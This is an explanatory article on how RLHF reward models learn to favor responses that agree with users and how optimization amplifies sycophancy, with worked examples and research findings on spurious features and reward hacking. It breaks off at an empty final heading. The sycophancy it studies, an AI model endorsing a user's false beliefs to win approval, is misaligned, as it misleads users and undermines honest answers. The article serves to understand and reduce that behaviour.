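# How reward models learn to favor agreement with the user, and how RLHF amplifies it

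## From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear. People compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they choose, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method in the 2010s on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. It became famous with ChatGPT. RLHF may also contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user, training on those scores should make such responses more common.

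### The pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Fresh from its first training on web text, it continues a prompt without necessarily answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and the result of that step is the base policy. "Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions. Here an action is a whole response, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. (Many authors write "reference policy" for this, and keep "base model" for the network before any fine-tuning.)

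The base policy then produces responses for people to compare. The classic example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The fine-tuning step used about 13,000 prompts and answers written by labelers. The comparison step used 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each one, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairs. The last step, optimization, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

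The second network learns only from the labelers' choices, so the criteria behind those choices matter. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the user wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these aims conflicted, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Even with shared instructions and a screening test, two labelers agreed on a given comparison only about 73% of the time. No network could match every labeler's choices, so it makes sense to predict how likely a labeler is to choose one response over the other.

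### From choices to scores

The usual way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has nothing to do with language in particular. Each item in a contest has a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to some score r, the rule for two responses y and y′ to a prompt x becomes

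P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the chance that a labeler prefers the first is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the first response scores 1 point higher, and to about 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Equivalently, the first score minus the second is the logarithm of the odds that the labeler prefers the first response.

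The reward model, also called a preference model (as in Sharma, Tong and colleagues' 2024 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*), is a network that supplies these scores. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. They then train the network to assign the highest possible probability to the labelers' actual choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A chosen response that leads by 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and one that trails by 2 adds about 2.13, so training adjusts the network mostly in response to the pairs it gets badly wrong.

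This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in the training step below. Rewards are therefore fixed only up to a constant per prompt, and only comparisons between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. A response that scores 3 on a question about tax is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a question about poetry.

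Bradley-Terry is also a fairly strong assumption. It gives each response one number, so the log odds must add up along a chain. If the log odds of preferring A to B are 1, and those of preferring B to C are 1, then those of preferring A to C must be 2. Human choices need not follow this pattern. Lambert treats the model as a useful approximation that often works well, and practitioners seem to regard it the same way.

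### The training objective

With the reward model in place, developers stop asking people and start optimizing. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushed without limit, this would end in a policy that repeats whichever response happens to score highest. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the base policy, training tries to maximize, for each prompt,

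(average reward of responses from π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated by drawing many responses from the new policy and averaging the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the new policy than under the base policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric: if the new policy drops half of what the base policy would have produced and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7, but it can be far larger if the new policy starts to produce responses that the base policy would almost never have produced.

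The number β is the optimization strength, and a larger β moves the policy further from where it began. Suppose the base policy gives one of two responses with equal probability, and the first scores 1 point higher than the second. Shifting the odds to 90–10 raises the average reward by 0.4 and produces a divergence of about 0.37. The penalty is the divergence divided by β, so at β = 1 the gain barely exceeds it. At β = 0.5 the penalty doubles to 0.74 and the shift is a net loss, while at β = 10 the penalty is under 0.04 and a larger shift would be better still. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

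Papers use β differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) divides the penalty by β, as above. Most other authors multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues, Lambert, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) all do this. A β of 0.1 in their notation is a β of 10 here.

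Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model learned from responses that the base policy produced, so its scores are reliable only for similar responses, and the penalty keeps the policy producing responses of that kind. Second, the penalty preserves some variety in the output. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the base policy toward high-reward responses, but practical algorithms only approximate it.

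Best-of-N is another common way to use the same comparisons. It leaves the network unchanged, draws N responses from the base policy, and keeps the one with the highest reward. N replaces β as the control on how far the output moves from the base policy. N = 1 gives the base policy itself, and a larger N selects responses with higher rewards. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence from the base policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16.

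Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from the base policy. There is still a reward in a sense, because the scaled log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the base policy replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

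Training in 2026 is more complicated than any of these. Lambert counts preference training as one of three parts of post-training (everything that happens after the first training on web text), alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Leading models go through many rounds of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, with weights that developers have to choose. One can still read the r in the objective as the weighted total of such signals, but the Bradley-Terry model then explains only the part of r that comes from people's choices.

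### Agreement and sycophancy

A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The wording of this hint follows a template that Sharma and colleagues used to test chatbots. Shapira and colleagues compare two possible replies. The first says the user is basically right and that an inactive body gradually converts muscle into fat. The second says muscle cannot become fat, though someone who eats too little may lose some muscle as the body breaks down protein.

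The first reply agrees and the second corrects. Agreement, A, is 1 if a response endorses the stance in the prompt and 0 if it does not. The stance is whatever position the user's message reveals, explicitly or not. Someone who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change has taken a stance, and so has someone who answers a chatbot's correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A does not depend on whether the response is true. If the user had guessed No, the reply that confirmed the guess would also have had A = 1, and it would have been correct.

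To account for truth, we measure sycophancy on false-stance prompts, where the user states or implies something false, as in the muscle question with its hint. A policy's sycophancy is its rate of agreement on these prompts, which is the probability that its response has A = 1, averaged over the prompts.

This definition is narrow and imperfect. Shapira and colleagues begin with a version of A that runs from 0 to 1 but use a two-valued version for much of their analysis, so an evasive "it depends" has to be counted as agreement or not. The definition also ignores why a response agrees. A model that is mistaken about the physiology would answer Yes with or without the hint, yet it would count as sycophantic on this prompt. Experimenters usually also ask the question in a neutral form to see whether the hint makes a difference. For amplification, the relevant comparison is instead between the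 rate of agreement after optimization and the rate under the base policy.

Many authors use "sycophancy" more broadly. Sharma and colleagues apply it whenever a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. OpenAI used it to describe an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Much of this behavior involves no checkable false claim, so a result about sycophancy in the narrow sense may not apply to it.

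The two muscle replies form a mixed pair, a comparison between one agreeing and one correcting response to the same prompt. If 60 of 100 labelers choose the correction, a reward model that fits those choices exactly will score it higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4. The reward gap for a prompt is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones, with each mean taken over what the base policy would produce. The unknown constant per prompt cancels in the subtraction. If these were the only two responses, the gap would be −0.4. If 60 labelers instead choose the agreeing reply, the gap is +0.4, and in a pipeline with a single reward, no later step checks whether that reply is factually correct.

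Two separate questions remain. How does agreement come to earn a higher reward than correction, even though labelers are instructed to care about the truth? And once it does, under what conditions does optimizing for that reward raise the rate of agreement on false-stance prompts above that of the base policy, and by how much?

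## How a correlation in the sampled responses becomes a feature of the reward

A reward model can learn to favor agreement even when the labelers don't. Labelers compare responses sampled from the base policy or similar models, and much of what users say in their prompts may well be true. When the user is right, the response that agrees with them is also the correct one. Labelers choose it because it is correct, but a reward model that can't check the facts can still predict many of their choices by giving higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

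### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of users' claims are true, and that labelers pick the correct response 90% of the time, whether or not it agrees with the user. Suppose also that mixed pairs come up equally often for true and false claims, and that the reward model can detect only one property of a response, its agreement with the user. On a true claim the agreeing response is the correct one, so it wins 90% of comparisons. On a false claim it wins 10%. Overall, agreement wins

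0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

of the mixed pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches this rate, so the reward model learns to score agreeing responses higher by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. That number is the learned weight of agreement.

The same weight applies to every prompt because this reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones. On false claims, labelers choose the correction nine times out of ten, which gives log odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favor of correction. The reward still favors agreement by 1.05, so it would score "yes, muscle turns into fat" above the reply that corrects the user, even though no labeler in the example chose a response because it agreed with the user.

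A reward model that gave both responses equal scores would have an average training loss of 0.69 per mixed pair. Scoring agreement lowers this to 0.57, and recognizing the correct response every time would lower it to 0.33. Scoring agreement therefore achieves about a third of the possible improvement without any knowledge of the subject. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls traits of this kind "survivor features" because they survive the compression of many different judgments into a single score.

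Real reward models can check some facts, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the network contains a rough fact-check that points to the correct response 75% of the time. The best-fitting weight on agreement falls only to about 0.94, and the reward still slightly favors the agreeing response when the check points the other way. If the check is right 90% of the time, the weight falls to 0.67 and the reward favors the response the check points to. The weight reaches zero only when the check is perfect. The reward starts to follow the check over the user when the check's accuracy passes 80%, the share of users' claims that are true. Below that, the user's opinion is better evidence than the check, so favoring it when the two conflict predicts labelers' choices better on average.

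The assumption about mixed pairs matters because two responses that both agree with the user provide no information about the value of agreement. Suppose a well-informed base policy agrees with 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Two randomly drawn responses form a mixed pair 9.5% of the time if the claim is true and 42% of the time if it is false. Even if 80% of prompts contain true claims, false claims supply slightly more than half of all mixed pairs. Agreement then wins only 48% of mixed pairs, and its learned weight is about −0.08. So the 80% in the example is best read as a share of mixed pairs, not of prompts. It can be that high if the base policy's agreement depends little on whether the user is right.

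### The ideal case

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the correlation does no harm. Shapira and colleagues analyze a reward model that can assign any score to any response and is fitted to how often labelers prefer each response to every other, for every prompt. If labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward reproduces those preference rates exactly. On a false claim, the correction would score 2.2 higher than the agreeing response, whatever happened on the true claims. A positive reward gap would then have to come from labelers who themselves prefer agreement.

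On this basis, Shapira and colleagues call sycophancy a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modeling. This conclusion follows from their idealization, whose limitations, they note, include finite data and limited networks. The worked example deliberately departs from this idealization, since its reward model must give all agreeing responses the same score.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, provide a way to see exactly what has to go wrong. They describe each response by a list of features, and split the list in two. Core features determine how good the response is (they call these "causal"). Spurious features, such as length, politeness or agreement, correlate with labelers' choices in the training data but don't affect quality. The score is a weighted sum of all of them. For each comparison,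 subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. Let μ be the average of these differences, and Σ the matrix of their average products. As long as differences in score are small, the best-fitting weights w satisfy approximately

Σw = 2μ.

Moya and colleagues derive this for DPO, where a scaling constant also appears; the version here is for a reward model. In the worked example, the only feature difference is +1 when the agreeing response wins and −1 when it loses. So μ is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, Σ is 1, and w is 0.96, close to the exact value of 1.05.

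A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. It may be more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. Or it may correlate with a core feature and receive some of the weight meant for that feature. They prove that if either condition holds, the weight on spurious features is "generically" not zero, even with unlimited data.

The word "generically" allows for exceptions, and the ideal case is one of them. Give the reward model in the example a second feature, correctness. The correct response wins 90% of the time, so the average difference in correctness is 0.8. Correctness and agreement point to the same response in 80% of pairs and to different ones in 20%, so their average product is 0.6. The equations become

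w(correct) + 0.6 w(agree) = 1.6
0.6 w(correct) + w(agree) = 0.96

and the solution is 1.6 for correctness and exactly zero for agreement. (Without the approximation, the weight on correctness is 2.2.) Agreement is more common in chosen responses and correlates with correctness, but the two effects cancel. The same happens whenever labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on core features that the reward model can represent.

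*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that training gives weight to spurious features even if every label matches the true quality of the responses. This isn't true in every case. In the two-feature example, the weight on agreement is zero whether labelers are right 90% or 100% of the time. With unlimited data, agreement keeps a nonzero weight only if it carries information about the labels that the reward model doesn't get from the core features.

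### What reopens the route

The most direct cause of losing that information is limited capacity. If the network can't distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one, the reward can't depend on correctness and depends on agreement instead, as in the original example. A reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, so it probably has about as much knowledge as the policy it judges, and its fact-checking is likely to be worst on the questions that are hard for the policy.

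Limited training data has the same effect. A fact that decides one comparison may never come up again, while agreement can be present or absent in any response to a user who takes a stance. The network therefore has far more comparisons from which to learn about agreement than about any particular fact.

Even a network that would eventually learn the right weights has the wrong ones early in training. Moya and colleagues show that the first training steps move each weight in proportion to its average difference, μ. In the two-feature example, these averages are 0.8 for correctness and 0.48 for agreement, so the weight on agreement at first grows 60% as fast as the weight on correctness. According to the approximate equations, if both weights start at zero, the weight on agreement peaks at about 0.38, when the weight on correctness is about 0.97, and then shrinks back toward zero. Stopping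 training at the peak would produce a reward model that still favors corrections of false claims, but by less than labelers do.

Unlimited data doesn't help if some combinations of features are missing. Suppose the comparisons involve only true claims. The agreeing response is then the correct one in every mixed pair, and any two weights that add up to 2.2 predict the labels equally well. But when a claim is false, the correct response is the one that disagrees. If neither weight is negative, the reward could then favor correction by 2.2, agreement by 2.2, or anything in between. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be impossible to distinguish from a relevant one at any sample size. In this situation, features that already have a strong representation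 in the network tend to get more of the weight.

In an experiment close to this case, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, correlated with quality at 0.99 in the training data. The trained model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it. It had evidently learned something about what makes a hotel good, since a model that relied only on the irrelevant details would have scored far below 50% in the last test.

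They got a starker result with a small neural network trained on artificial features, which they scrambled so that the network had to separate the core features from the spurious ones itself. When they reversed the correlation, its accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Their theory predicts this, because it splits the error on new data into a part due to estimation, which shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, and a part due to the changed correlation, which doesn't shrink.

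Distribution shift determines how much harm a spurious weight does, though it doesn't create the weight. The reward model that scores only agreement predicts labelers' choices on 74% of mixed pairs when 80% of the claims are true. Its accuracy falls to 50% when half the claims are true and to 26% when 20% are. Moya and colleagues call spurious learning benign as long as the correlation stays as it was in training. This holds for average accuracy, but sycophancy concerns false-stance prompts, and on those the reward in the example is wrong even without a shift.

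It is less clear how often such correlations mislead real training methods. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related method called KTO on artificial tasks in mathematics, instruction following and answering questions from documents. The spurious pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training data. Performance often, but not always, declined at 90%.

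### Measuring reliance, and what a tie does

When there are many spurious features, a single weight is a poor measure of how much the reward model relies on them, since some weights may be negative and some features may hardly vary. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) instead use a quantity they call spurious energy. They split the score difference in each comparison into a core part and a spurious part, then average the square of the spurious part. Squaring prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, and a feature that never differs between responses adds nothing. In the worked example, the spurious part is 1.05 in size for every mixed pair, so the energy is about 1.1. The energy is zero once the reward model can recognize correctness and has finished training.

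They then derive how this energy changes when the training data include a tie, a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. Each of the two counts as the winner half the time. If the model's current score difference for the pair is m, the average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is smallest at m = 0. A tie therefore pushes the model toward scoring both responses equally. The push acts only on the spurious weights, and its strength is proportional to tanh(m/2). It vanishes if the scores are already equal, grows with the difference between them, and levels off when the difference is large.

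A strong push doesn't always help, because the model refits its core weights at the same time, and a tie whose features point in an unhelpful direction can even raise the energy. For small changes, the effects of several ties add up, so the best small set is the ties with the largest predicted reductions in energy. Predicting these reductions requires the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The paper proves that if the feature differences in the ties follow a Gaussian distribution with the same geometry as the training data, the best rule that uses only scores is to pick the ties with the largest |m|.

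This method is hard to apply to agreement. If one response agrees with a factual claim and the other disagrees, the pair usually isn't a tie, because one of them is wrong. Tied pairs that differ in agreement would have to come from questions of taste, or from responses that differ only in a phrase such as "you're right".

### Confounders and the invariance test

A spurious feature typically correlates with the label because of a confounder, a common cause of both. For length, the confounder might be thoroughness. Thorough answers tend to be both longer and better, and labelers choose them because they are better. For agreement, the confounder is the content of the answer. When the user is right, the right content makes a response both correct and in agreement with the user, and labelers choose it because it is correct. In both cases, changing the feature alone would not change the label.

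Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turn this into a condition on the reward model, which they call counterfactual invariance. Let T be a prompt and response together, Z the spurious feature, and T(z) what the prompt and response would have been if Z had had the value z. The reward r is invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A reward model depends on a feature if changing only that feature changes the reward. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues apply a matching condition to people, calling a feature spurious if changing it while holding the core features fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. A reward model has learned a spurious feature if its scores depend on a feature that meets this condition.

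Changing only one feature of a response is often difficult. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what a response of length 100 would have been at length 50. Agreement seems even harder to change alone, because a response that switches sides on a factual question also switches between right and wrong. Changing the user's stance instead avoids this problem. If the hint in the muscle and fat prompt changes from "I think the answer is Yes" to "I think the answer is No" and the two replies stay the same, each reply is as true or false as before, but the one that agreed with the user now disagrees.

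Rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, so the test has to use the score difference between the two replies under each hint. The reward model in the worked example scores the Yes reply 1.05 higher than the other reply when the user suggests Yes and 1.05 lower when the user suggests No, so changing the hint shifts the difference by 2.1. A reward model that matched those labelers' preferences would score the Yes reply 2.2 lower under both hints, so the difference wouldn't change.

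Researchers often replace invariance with a condition that is easier to check, that the reward is statistically independent of the feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states its condition in this form, and Wang and colleagues derive it from their causal diagram as a necessary consequence of invariance. The derivation requires that no common cause links the feature to quality, but the worked example has one. Because users are usually right, a reward that depended only on correctness, giving 2.2 to correct responses and 0 to others, would average 1.76 for agreeing responses and 0.44 for correcting ones. This reward would fail the independence check even though it passes the invariance test.

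Lamparth and colleagues define spurious features without counterfactuals. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other features on a chosen list. This definition is easier to apply, but whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the list. In the worked example, agreement is spurious if the list includes correctness and relevant if it doesn't. They acknowledge that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are causal.

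### Length as the comparison case

Length is probably the best-known spurious feature in reward modeling, and the learned correlation can look harmless before reinforcement learning. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares the proxy reward used in training with a "gold" reward that stands in for the true one. On responses from the fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning, both rewards rise with the logarithm of length at almost the same rate. For a proxy based on Llama, the slopes differ by only 0.004. The proxy therefore gives length about the right weight on these responses, so a correction fitted to them can't remove the length effect that appears after reinforcement learning has changed the responses.

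The direction of the length bias also depends on the data. Reward models tend to favor longer answers in conversation. Yang and colleagues trained several on solutions to mathematics problems, grouped the preferred solutions in the test data by length, and compared each group's average reward. The standard reward model and two alternatives gave clearly lower rewards to longer solutions. This reversal suggests that the bias is more likely learned from each dataset than a general preference for long text. However, the test does not strictly check whether rewards are invariant to length, because long and short solutions may also differ in other ways.

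Audits of open reward models find large differences between them. *Reward Auditor* (2025) examines 26 popular reward models by perturbing test items from a benchmark called RM-Bench and measuring the effect on the models' judgments. The detailed results for chat questions include these three models:

| Reward model | Perturbations with a significant effect (of 10) | Was the effect of changing length significant? |
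|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0 | No |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2 | No |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 7 | No |

According to the audit, some reward models may rely more on superficial word matching than on meaning, and changes in structure and length also cause significant problems. The table shows that this need not be true of every model, and that a developer's newer model isn't always more robust than its older one.

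Length and agreement may also be hard to separate. Lamparth and colleagues found the two coupled in the responses of eight language models. If sycophantic responses are systematically longer or shorter than others, a test that compares existing responses by length will also partly measure agreement, and vice versa.

### Planted phrases of agreement

The tests that come closest to measuring agreement plant a phrase in the training data and check whether the reward model learns to score responses higher for containing it. Wang and colleagues took questions from Sharma and colleagues' dataset and added a hint in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected response with 20% probability. If exactly one response in each pair had the phrase and the reward model could use no other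 feature, it would learn a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4, for the phrase.

They then trained Llama-3 8B against the resulting reward model and drew 50 responses to each test prompt. For 92.67% of the prompts, all 50 responses contained the phrase. This overstates the reward's effect, because the language model had already been fine-tuned on the chosen responses and tended to produce the phrase by default. But when they started from the same fine-tuned model and used a reward model trained to ignore the phrase, the figure was 19.78%, so the reward clearly made a large difference. The user's guess was correct in every prompt, however, so the experiment measures how consistently the model uses the phrase rather than sycophancy as defined here.

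Yang and colleagues tested this directly by training reward models on human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, after adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses. If they placed the phrase independently in the two responses, it was in the chosen response in about 94% of the pairs where only one response had it. In the test data, they added it to 30% of responses on both sides, so it no longer predicted which response was preferred. The standard reward model picked the preferred response 59.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the same kind of model trained and tested without the phrase. The drop in accuracy was smaller on four other datasets, averaging 5.8 points, and was only 0.2 points on one of them, TruthfulQA.

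The drop of 11.4 points is larger than reliance on the phrase alone would explain. With independent placement, 42% of the test pairs have the phrase in only one response. A model that always chose that response, and was as accurate as before on the other pairs, would still have scored about 62%. The remaining three points of the drop suggest that the model also learned less about quality because of the shortcut. However, the phrase doesn't endorse any claim by the user, so this is evidence about how reward models treat a predictive marker, and only indirectly about agreement.

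## When labelers themselves prefer agreement

In the last section's example, the reward came to favor agreement even though the labelers never chose a response because it agreed with the user. Real labelers may tend to choose the agreeing response even when the user is wrong. If they do, the reward model can learn that preference directly, without a shortcut, and a more accurate reward model will reproduce it more closely. Shapira and colleagues work out when this preference gives agreement a higher reward, assuming a reward model with unlimited data and capacity.

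### The mixed-pair bias statistic

For a false-stance prompt, such as the muscle question with its hint, suppose the data only compared agreeing replies with each other and corrections with each other. Adding 5 to the score of every agreeing reply would then not change the predicted preference for any pair in the data. A reward gap between the two groups therefore has to come from mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing reply with a correction.

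Shapira and colleagues therefore summarize labelers' choices on mixed pairs in one number, the mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = average of log [P(y₁ beats y₀) / P(y₀ beats y₁)].

Here y₁ is a random agreeing response from the base policy, y₀ is a random correcting one, and P is the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other. B is the average log odds that the labeler prefers the agreeing response.

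If labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, B equals the reward gap. The best-fitting reward then reproduces every P exactly, so the log odds for each mixed pair equal r(y₁) − r(y₀). Over all mixed pairs, the log odds average to B, and r(y₁) − r(y₀) averages to the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones, which is the reward gap.

B is defined for a single prompt and measures a preference for the user's side, whichever side that is. It can be positive both for a user who thinks a policy is good and for one who thinks it is bad. Changing the hint, as in the invariance test, can therefore separate a preference for agreement from a preference for particular content.

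Suppose labelers judge the same two muscle replies under both hints. When the user suggests Yes, which is wrong, they choose the agreeing reply 40% of the time, so B is −0.4. When the user suggests No, they choose the agreeing reply 83% of the time, so B is 1.6. Half the sum of these values, 0.6, is the labelers' preference for agreement, which raises B under both hints. Half the difference, 1.0, is their preference for the correct answer, which lowers B when the user suggests Yes and raises it when the user suggests No. Although these labelers prefer agreement, a reward model fitted to their choices would still favor the correction on the false-stance prompt. B would be positive there only if their preference for agreement were stronger than their preference for correct answers.

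### Winning most comparisons isn't enough

A majority of wins for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive B either, because B averages log odds and log odds have no floor. Suppose 80% of the base policy's agreeing responses beat a correction with probability 0.8, and the other 20% are so bad that they win with probability 0.002. Agreement wins about 64% of mixed pairs, but

B = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.002/0.998) = 1.11 − 1.24 = −0.13.

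The reward model would give agreeing responses a lower average score, even though labelers choose them almost two-thirds of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%.

The rare bad responses have to lose by a very wide margin, though. Each ordinary agreeing response leads by ln 4, or 1.39, and there are four of them for every bad one, so a bad one has to trail by more than 5.55 to make the average negative. That means odds worse than 1 to 256, or a win probability below 0.4%. If the bad responses won 1% of the time, B would be +0.19. The margin can be smaller when bad responses are more common. If they made up 40% of agreeing responses, they would only have to win less than one time in nine, and agreement could still win up to 52% of mixed pairs.

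Near-unanimous rejection is probably uncommon among ordinary replies. The InstructGPT labelers, for example, agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Near-unanimous rejection might occur if some of the replies that agree with the user were offensive or incoherent. Even then, a dataset would need thousands of such comparisons to tell a win probability of 0.2% from one of 0.4%, and a real reward model may not learn scores that low. The example is mainly a reason to be cautious about win rates, which most of the empirical studies report.

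### When no set of scores fits

B equals the reward gap only if log odds add up along chains of comparisons, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Human choices can violate this even if each labeler is consistent, since a mixture of people with different tastes generally doesn't follow the model. Shapira and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Let ε be the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, as a difference between predicted and actual win probabilities, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

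reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

The denominator comes from the slope of the log odds, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) at probability p. An error of one percentage point changes the log odds by 0.04 near 50%, but by about 1 near 99%. If B is 0.4 and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the reward gap must be positive if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With probabilities as extreme as 1% or 99%, the average error would have to be below 0.4 points, so the guarantee helps little when labelers are nearly unanimous.

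A counterexample with four responses shows that the sign of the reward gap can flip. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. Labelers prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. The strong preference for b over d is the main reason B is about 0.32. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, however, places all four responses within about 0.4 of each other, and the reward gap is about −0.07. This is consistent with the bound because the model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by 17 points on average.

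Shapira and colleagues constructed these preferences as an illustration, and nothing suggests that real labelers often have similar ones. When preferences depart less from the model, B still predicts the sign of the reward gap, so it matters whether B is positive for real labelers on false-stance prompts.

### What predicts choices in HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of chatbot responses. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of the dataset and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and writing quality. Two of the features were agreement with the beliefs and preferences the user had stated and agreement with those the user had only implied. They scored each comparison as +1, −1, or 0 for a tie.

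They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which is in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the features. "Bayesian" means that each weight starts with a probability distribution centered on zero, which is then updated using the data. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the features seem to capture most of what is predictable about these choices.

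Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which response labelers preferred. Sharma and colleagues report the combined effect of stated and implied beliefs because the regression couldn't reliably separate the two. The result held when they left out a sixth of the data at a time and when they removed other features one by one, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some of these runs. No single feature changed the probability that labelers preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. A change of that size would raise an even chance to 56%, or log odds of about 0.24.

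The regression gave positive weights to both agreement and truthfulness, each at most about 0.24. The weight on agreement measures its effect when two responses are equally truthful. When the user's stance is false, the agreeing response is normally less truthful, so its log odds are the weight on agreement minus the weight on truthfulness, plus whatever the other features contribute. Together, these two weights could favor the agreeing response by at most 56 to 44, and they could also favor the correction. The regression is therefore good evidence that these labelers preferred agreement, but not that they preferred it more strongly than truth.

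Some of the labelers' apparent preference for agreement may actually be a preference for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness labels, and whenever it misjudged the facts, the regression could attribute to agreement an effect that was due to correctness. As the last section described, a reward model can make the same error even when labelers have no bias toward agreement. Sharma and colleagues got similar results when Claude 2 produced the labels, but the two models may well make the same factual mistakes.

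### Persuasive agreement against corrections

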